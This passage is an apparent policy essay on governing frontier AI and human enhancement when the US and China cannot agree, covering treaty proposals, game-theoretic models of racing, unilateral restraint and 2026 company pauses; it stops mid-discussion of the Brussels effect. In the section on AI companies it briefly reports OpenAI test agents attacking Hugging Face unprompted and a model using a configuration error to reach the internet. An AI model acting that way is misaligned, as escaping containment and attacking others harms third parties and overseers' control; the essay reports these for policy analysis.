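# Governing AI and human enhancement when the great powers cannot agree on common rules

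## Why the great powers may fail to agree, and what a backup must do

When one country develops artificial intelligence (AI) or human enhancement, every other country may have to live with the consequences. AI means computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Human enhancement means changing a healthy person's body, brain or genes to raise abilities beyond what health requires, for example with a drug that keeps a pilot alert through a second night without sleep or an implant that improves memory. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. It can be used for enhancement or to remove a disease gene, which most people would call medicine, and both uses rely on the same laboratory tools.

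The main dangers from AI come from frontier models, the most capable at a given date, and from the superintelligence that may follow them, which would be far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system might escape its makers' control, or give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else. Human enhancement threatens slower harms, including injuries to children who could not consent, an increasingly entrenched gap between enhanced and unenhanced people, and pressure on each state to enhance its soldiers because its rivals do.

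The obvious remedy is a common regime: one set of rules, with checking and enforcement, that all the great powers accept. A great power here means a state so strong that no outsider can enforce a rule on the technology against it, which today mainly means the United States and China. If either refuses, there is no common regime. A backup strategy is a way to reduce the danger that does not depend on one. The options include self-restraint by states and companies, laws that reach foreign firms, matching national bans, partial coalitions, supply controls, building a lead, deterring rivals, and preparing for the harm. Which of these can work depends a good deal on why the powers failed to agree, because a backup that runs into the same obstacle will fail too.

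### What full agreement would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed treaty that would stop the race outright. The United States and China would lead the coalition through a small executive council. The treaty limits compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the calculation done on them, which is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows smaller runs freely. That ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Because better algorithms can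 raise capability without extra chips, the treaty also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

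*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), published in July by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, recommends a slowdown instead. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the text, describes how this would work. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, while people and AIs work out how to make a stronger system trustworthy. Companies publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that there is no world regulator; each country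 polices its own companies and lets the others check. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centres built since it was made, so that a renewed race would not start with far more compute than the old one. The forecasters give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that it is still worth recommending a good plan to people who will probably not listen.

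A comparable regime for enhancement would have to list forbidden changes to the body or the genome, open clinics to inspection, and punish states that shelter the work. Unlike a regime for AI, it could not monitor compliance by counting chips.

### Five obstacles

An agreement that would benefit both sides can still fail because one would gain more. Astral Codex Ten imagines AI-driven growth of 150% a year in America and 100% in China. From an equal start, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years, and China would be very rich but have good reason to be afraid. Today, a treaty that set equal limits would benefit China more, because the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of their treaty. Side payments could in principle make up the difference, but Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*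 that Washington wants concessions from other countries on trade, bases and intelligence, and hardly any on AI regulation.

Verification, meaning ways to check that another party keeps to a limit, is partly a solvable engineering problem. Rodriguez and Cox report the Plan A team's estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres which states could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. It is harder to settle what inspectors might see in the process, because both governments increasingly treat their leading models as strategic assets. Leicht argues that research has made checks technically possible but has not placed them above suspicion. Astral Codex Ten presents the Plan A scheme as "trustless", safe even if the other side cheats as hard as it can. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political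 Feasibility*, answers that each side must still trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, and the other's willingness not to spy under cover of inspection. That objection seems right, but a scheme that needs less trust is still an improvement on one that needs more. Human enhancement is much harder to inspect. An embryo laboratory has no power station beside it to reveal its location, and the evidence of a violation is a child's genome, which few societies would let a foreign inspector read.

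Agreement is harder when a technology has military value. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, observes that in general "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." States could outlaw biological and chemical weapons partly because some strong countries thought these less effective than other weapons they had. Lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human operator, look more useful, and by December 2021 eight years of talks in Geneva had produced little more than an agreement to talk for ten more days. Trager also notes that although the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons ban on a large scale, the ban still meant that no scientist could admit to the work, and only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to have such weapons. A rule can therefore do some good while a great power breaks it, provided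 the others do not need what it forbids. AI fails that condition more clearly than most kinds of enhancement do. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is sensible, but as reported it does not require either army to give up any weapons.

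Distrust does harm even when both governments would prefer safety. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, and other states feel less safe and respond in kind. Trager warns that this can lead states to deploy autonomous weapons without adequate safety testing, just to keep up. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes a small example. In the same week as the November summit in Shenzhen, Washington tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries, and analysts expected Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind. Washington can see the measure as closing a loophole, while Beijing may see it as preparation to win.

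A state must also trust the other side's next government. Analysts told CNA that Trump had less room to keep his promises after his party lost both chambers of Congress that month. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Monitoring can reveal a breach, as Friedman notes, but it does not give states a reason to keep accepting a deal once the technology, the leaders and the balance of power have changed.

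Even if the powers overcame all of these obstacles, they might still want different things. A system that one government uses to keep public order may look like repression to another, and a persuasive AI may be considered advertising or manipulation depending on who runs it. Leicht adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters, and that each one's view changes abruptly when it starts to take the subject seriously, so a compromise over deepfakes may not last until the argument is about weapons. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Plan A gives little detail on how to settle such differences. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* grants that the plan explains how each side would see,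 and could destroy, the other's compute, but objects that it has no decision procedures, which the powers would need in order to decide when to raise a shared ceiling. In human enhancement, disagreement about aims may well be the largest of the five obstacles, because no inspection can establish whether raising a child's expected intelligence is a benefit, a private choice or a wrong.

### Deadlock, and a fear the rivals share

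*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argues that neither better summits nor clearer principles can fix the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. International bodies cannot enforce anything against either country. Companies have the expertise and the money. The paper compares an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud firms in 2026 with €1 billion for implementing and enforcing the European Union's AI Act. Even allies disagree about basic facts. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress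 may have to wait for a crisis, and they want governments to prepare for one.

Much of this is persuasive, especially the part about enforcement, but the claim about American incentives goes too far. Domestic regulation can restrain an American laboratory, but it can't protect against a Chinese model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen. Washington does need something from Beijing to address that danger. Talks also did not stay at the standstill that the paper described in March. The two governments agreed in September to a dialogue on superintelligence, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

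There is also evidence that the rivals fear the same things. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that a Geneva security-policy centre republished, finds four dangers recurring across very different political systems:

- cyberattacks that escalate, for instance against infrastructure or nuclear command
- help for terrorists in making biological or chemical weapons
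- manipulation of people on a large scale
- AI systems that their operators cannot predict or control

The article also reports that governments have similar ideas about regulation. South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with about 10^26 FLOP or more, and an American draft bill proposes a similar threshold. Several governments favour testing such models before release and reporting serious incidents quickly. New York's law requires reports within about 72 hours.

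The shared fear is real enough to support testing and warnings, but it is a long way from a common regime. The article promotes a report that argues for a global compact, so it has reason to stress agreement. The American testing scheme it cites is voluntary and expressly rejects licensing. The article suggests a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a hundred to a thousand times above the point at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether, and a model above the article's threshold would face extra scrutiny rather than a ban. Bessent himself said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The fear may matter more because it changes what a race is worth to the winner.

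### Two games

We can use game theory to model two states that must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on a dangerous technology or race to develop it. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order and spacing matter. Each entry shows what a state receives, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
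| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state that races alone gets 4. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the rival does not help. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is 3*p* and that of racing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, even when a state is certain that its rival will hold back.

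Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner also fears what it would create. Racing is then worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, which means *p* must be at least one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes: two states that expect restraint both hold back and get 3, and two that expect a race both race and get 1. The more attractive a lone victory is, the more confident each state must be that the other will hold back. If racing alone is worth 2.5, the threshold rises to two thirds, and if it is worth 3, a state must be certain of the other's restraint for holding back to be as good as racing.

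Fear on one side is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose China values a lone victory at 2 and the United States values it at 4. The United States races whatever China does, China foresees this and races too, and both end with 1. The same happens if the United States also values victory at 2 but China wrongly believes it values victory at 4. It therefore matters whether each government knows the other is afraid, so even a nonbinding shared list of dangers has some value.

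The games call for different backups. In a prisoner's dilemma, a strategy has to change the payoffs. Deterrence can do this by threatening a lone racer with losses. Any penalty greater than 1 lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Supply controls can make racing slower or more expensive, and a coalition can reserve trade or technology for states that comply. Building a lead also suits this game, since a state that builds one assumes its rival will race and tries to make the race end well. Unilateral restraint works badly because the restrained state gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

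In an assurance game, the aim is to raise each power's confidence that the other will hold back. Visible self-restraint, matching national bans, exchanges of test results and groundwork for a later treaty all help. Preparing for harm also helps, because a better-protected power needs less confidence in the other to hold back itself. If better defences raise the payoff of holding back alone from 0 to 0.5, the confidence required falls from one half to one third.

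A government seldom knows which game it is in, and the wrong tool can do harm. In a prisoner's dilemma, gestures of trust invite exploitation. In an assurance game, the security dilemma appears again, because a rival that sees a chip embargo or a sprint for the lead concludes that restraint is over. A state that would have held back when it was 60% confident that the other side would do the same races when its confidence falls to 40%.

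### Four tests for a backup

First, a backup must work even if Washington and Beijing do not both sign it, because a plan that needs both signatures is itself a common regime. Most backups still need consent from someone else, such as a national parliament, a company's board or an allied government that hosts a key supplier, and any of them can refuse or later withdraw it.

A strategy's coverage is the range of activities it affects. Monitoring large data centres covers the training of frontier models, but it does nothing about an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) once copies are in circulation. Similarly, a ban on implanting edited embryos does not cover drugs or brain implants.

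Some of the activity that a strategy restricts will move to places that allow it. This is called leakage, and the amount that a strategy can tolerate differs between the technologies. The harm from embryo editing grows roughly with the number of births, so one clinic abroad undoes only a little of a ban's effect. With AI, a single project could be the entire danger, and its speed matters most. The Plan A team assumes that a cheating state could hide about 1.5% of its compute and, according to Astral Codex Ten, calculates that a secret project on those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If better algorithms shortened that to two years, the same leak would defeat the plan.

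The remaining test is whether a strategy makes conflict or a later agreement more likely. Some backups leave behind inspectors, shared measurements and officials who know whom to call, while others use up the trust that a treaty would need. A country can threaten to wreck a rival's data centres without anyone's consent, and the threat could reach the world's largest projects. But a single power failure mistaken for an attack might start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

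## Holding back alone: restraint by one state or one company

A unilateral norm is a rule that one state or company adopts without a promise from others. It is the easiest fallback to start when states cannot agree on common rules, because a government can stop work on a dangerous weapon without asking anyone abroad, and a company can postpone an AI model with only its board's approval and its investors' patience. But one careful developer lowers the danger from AI only slightly if the others carry on as before, so most of the value of restraint depends on how rivals respond.

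A government or company can show that it intends to hold back by giving up something that a party planning to race would probably keep. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington sincerely wants to hold back. A sincere Washington would make a given sacrifice 90% of the time, and an insincere one 30% of the time. After seeing the sacrifice, Beijing should raise its estimate to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.18), or two thirds. That may be enough in an assurance game, where each side holds back if it is confident enough that the other will. If the sacrifice is so small that an insincere government would also make it 90% of the time, Beijing learns nothing and its estimate stays at 40%.

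A first step also gives the rival something specific to copy and gives outsiders a standard for judging everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the commercial version of this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions.

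### Osgood's graduated steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a government to move first without inviting exploitation, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. The government announces that it means to reduce tension, then names a small step and a date and invites the other side to respond in whatever way it chooses. It carries out the step on time whether or not the other side has responded. The step must be visible to the rival and small enough that the government could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. Osgood assumed that both superpowers would keep their nuclear deterrents throughout.

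If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it does nothing, the government keeps taking small steps in different fields for a while, because one gesture seldom overcomes years of suspicion. If the rival exploits a step, the government resists that move only enough to restore the earlier position, and keeps the offer open.

John F. Kennedy came close to trying this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within weeks Nikita Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this "the Kennedy experiment", but it was a poor test of unilateral restraint because the Cuban missile crisis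 had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that talks on a test ban would open in Moscow. His announcement may have helped the two leaders reach a deal they were already looking for.

### Three times the United States moved first

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. His government destroyed its stocks over the next few years. This was a modest sacrifice, because his advisers thought that such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give weaker states a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Nixon's decision helped to revive a British proposal for a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax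 escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

The convention did not provide for inspections, so neither side could check the other. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. Even genuine restraint cannot reassure a rival that does not believe in it. The United States lost little from the Soviet deception, because it had given up a weapon it did not need.

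The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 went much better. On 27 September, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do something similar. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with matching withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two sides pulled back thousands of warheads within about a year. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

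Neither side could count the other's tactical warheads, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished what it promised. But both leaders wanted these weapons back under firm control before the Soviet Union broke up. Gorbachev had his own reasons to act, and Bush's announcement let him do so and made the decision easier to defend at home.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and smash into a satellite. A Russian test five months earlier had scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The United States gave up little by making the promise, because it had already destroyed a satellite this way in 2008 and could still keep the missiles and test them without hitting anything. More than thirty countries made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly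 called on all states to do so, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

Russia and China voted against the resolution, objecting that it did not cover other weapons in space, and India abstained. These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed a satellite in such a test, so the pledge set a standard mostly among states that had nothing to give up. Radar can detect the debris from a breach, which makes the pledge far easier to check than either of the earlier ones.

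Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that whether a rival follows a first act of restraint depends more on whether it already has its own reasons to want the same thing than on whether others can check the restraint. The withdrawals of 1991 achieved the most of the three with almost no checks, while the rivals who mattered refused to join the anti-satellite pledge even though it is easy to check. Checks become more important later, when a state has to decide whether it can safely go further.

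### AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company can abandon a rule it set for itself, and competition gives it a continuing reason to do so.

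Accidents then pushed OpenAI toward restraint. In July, AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. The pause was mainly a repair after an accident and would be hard to call an offer to rivals, although OpenAI later cited it as one reason the industry needs shared standards.

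Amodei made something much closer to an Osgood move on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and linked to the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", the familiar source of the phrase. He asked frontier companies to admit outside evaluators, much as banks sometimes host government supervisors. The evaluators would have access like an employee's, check that the companies follow their own safety practices, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Admitting evaluators does not itself slow development, but Amodei considers it the key to verifying any later promise to slow down.

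Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same on the day the essay appeared. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Carrying out the pledges took longer and exposed disagreements. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from 15 October, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic had become more open by the time it gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi,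 sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
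| Control over publication | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.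 So OpenAI matched the step in part. thezvi welcomes the agreements and credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable assessors, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its agreements with the firms support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor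 or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or a single method of testing.

The accord brought in companies that had made no pledge of their own, and its signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out common practices. But "an outside evaluator" is a much weaker requirement than "employee-like access". A company that promised employee-like access can now settle for an outside evaluator and still truthfully claim that it has kept its word to the president.

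Anthropic took the most expensive step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay and promised to extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than a hundred other staff will follow. Continuing smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time.

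Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model, during which it may use the model for safety work but not to make later models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, about four to six times as long as the company was willing to wait alone. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

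OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of capability. They write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They do not settle how their proposals would be enforced. Their statement gives Anthropic a proposal to discuss, but not the evidence of restraint that a matching delay would have provided.

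Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this restraint cost. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, although a broker's recommendation and the company's inclusion in a share index came on the same day. It also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that slower development suits the laboratories because each new model is more expensive than the last. If he is right, a delay is weaker evidence of a company's good intentions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and argues that the industry should not police itself even if his concern is sincere. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants Congress to make the rules binding.

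### An unconditional pause, a conditional promise and a matched step

An unconditional pause is the strongest signal, because the party that pauses bears the loss whether or not anyone follows. But it also leaves the rival free to gain by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, the rival races because it gets 4 by doing so and 3 by joining the pause.

The promise "we stop if they stop" changes that calculation. A rival that believes the promise is choosing between shared restraint, worth 3, and a shared race, worth 1, so it should hold back. If the rival refuses, the promiser has lost nothing. But the promise is easy to make insincerely. Once the rival has stopped, racing would be worth 4 to the promiser and restraint only 3, and the rival can see this in advance. Both sides may also wait for the other to stop first.

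A promise to stop only if rivals do becomes less likely to take effect as the number of rivals grows. If a company will stop only when four others do, and each of the four has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A promise to stop once others have stopped may never take effect, but different wording can help. Kennedy's pledge not to conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere applied "so long as" other states did not do so, so it took effect immediately and would end if another state tested.

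Leading AI companies have talked about collective restraint for years without quite promising it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment and gives rivals no reason to change course. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Clearly saying yes would require almost nothing of Anthropic and would at least show Beijing and OpenAI that the obstacle is their participation.

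Companies also face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be forming a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination would need government support. Separate announcements are probably safer legally than a joint agreement, which gives companies a practical reason to lead by example.

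Matched steps avoid some of these problems by dividing restraint into small parts. Suppose the payoffs above are divided by ten, so that each step is worth 0.3 to each side if both take it, 0.1 if neither does, and 0.4 to a side that races while the other holds back. A side that cheats on one step gains 0.1, but if the other then stops cooperating, the cheater loses 0.2 on every later step. When another step follows with probability *q*, the expected number of later steps is *q*/(1 − *q*), so cheating brings no net gain if 0.2*q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.1, that is, if *q* is at least one third. Both sides must also be unsure which step will be the last. If they know, each expects the other to cheat on that step, so neither has a reason to cooperate on the step before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first step.

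This argument depends on catching the cheat while the other side can still respond. Breaking a promise about tactical nuclear weapons yields a few warheads, but secretly training a much stronger AI might bring such a large advantage that the later steps never happen. Steps on AI therefore need to be small relative to the advantage that cheating could bring, and checks have to be frequent.

They also need a common measure. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. OpenAI has published how its models' scores have changed over time, which is useful because rivals can do the same. But Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and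 that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures, which come from the company's internal code. Embedded evaluators could help. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic might confirm that a model is not in training, so a rival would not need to rely on Amodei's word.

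### Leaving the frontier to the less careful

Amodei makes the main case against stopping, calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Similarly, a company that stops alone may lose its customers and best researchers to a less cautious rival, and with them its influence over how others behave. The rival would then build the frontier model only slightly later than the first company would have.

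This is a good argument against an open-ended pause by one company whose rivals are close behind, but a weaker one against the steps companies have actually taken. A developer six months ahead that delays for six weeks is still more than four months ahead, though that does not settle how much the remaining lead can improve safety. Embedded evaluators need not delay training. thezvi also thinks the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei says, so the argument is more convincing for Anthropic competing with OpenAI than for the United States competing with China.

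Every developer can also make this argument about the others. OpenAI can make it about xAI, and a Chinese laboratory can make it about the American companies. In an assurance game, where each developer would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, a visible step by one of them is what is missing. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, the others will exploit that step, so the careful developer has to be able to reverse it. Osgood's advice to start small suits a developer that does not know which game it is in.

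So far the companies' example has had little visible effect on the two governments. Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. That reaction is understandable, because Amodei had paired his call for restraint with support for tighter limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Osgood let the first mover keep its defences, but if a plan slows the rival more than the leader, the rival will see it as a way for the leader to win. The United States would be more persuasive if it gave up something Beijing fears and Beijing could see that it had done so.

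Holding back alone is usually less of a disadvantage in human enhancement. A country that declines to give its pilots an untested drug can adopt it ten years later if it proves safe and useful, and is unlikely to have lost a war by waiting. Biologists have also shown that a voluntary pause can spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the hazards. Researchers generally complied, although no law required it, and most of the work resumed under safety guidelines within about two years. Waiting was bearable because the scientists knew one another, published their results, and expected to be allowed to continue. A military laboratory that enhances soldiers in secret is much more like the Soviet anthrax plant, and an announcement by its government that the programme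 had closed would not give anyone abroad a good reason to believe it.

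## National rules that reach foreign developers

A law binds a company more firmly than a rule it wrote for itself, which it can abandon, as Anthropic did in February. A government can also apply its laws to foreign companies without their home countries' agreement, usually by requiring products sold in its market to meet the local standard. If a company finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere, the standard spreads to countries that never adopted it.

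Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect because most examples come from the European Union (EU). Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can spread its standards without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. The effect is *de facto* when companies choose to follow EU rules in other markets, and *de jure* when foreign governments copy those rules into their own law. Bradford (2021) adds in *The European Union in a globalised world* that companies can converge on one standard even while great powers disagree, because the stricter regulator prevails. If that held for frontier AI, Europe could make models safer everywhere without agreement from the United States or China.

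### Five conditions

Bradford's theory starts with a large market that companies cannot easily ignore. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy people, and AI companies want them as customers to help cover enormous computing bills. But a developer with enough sales in America or China can survive without Europe, at least for a while.

The government also needs the capacity to regulate, and the EU's is weak. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the whole AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has about 125. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises the office.

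The third condition is the political will to make strict rules. The EU appears to have it, since its AI Act is stricter than any American federal law, but European governments have already postponed parts of the Act.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the people a rule protects cannot move away from it. Consumers mostly stay where they live, whereas banks can shift capital to a country with laxer rules. AI makes the condition less reliable, because users can reach a foreign service without leaving home. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes Chinese researchers using American models through overseas proxies, although the American companies officially block them.

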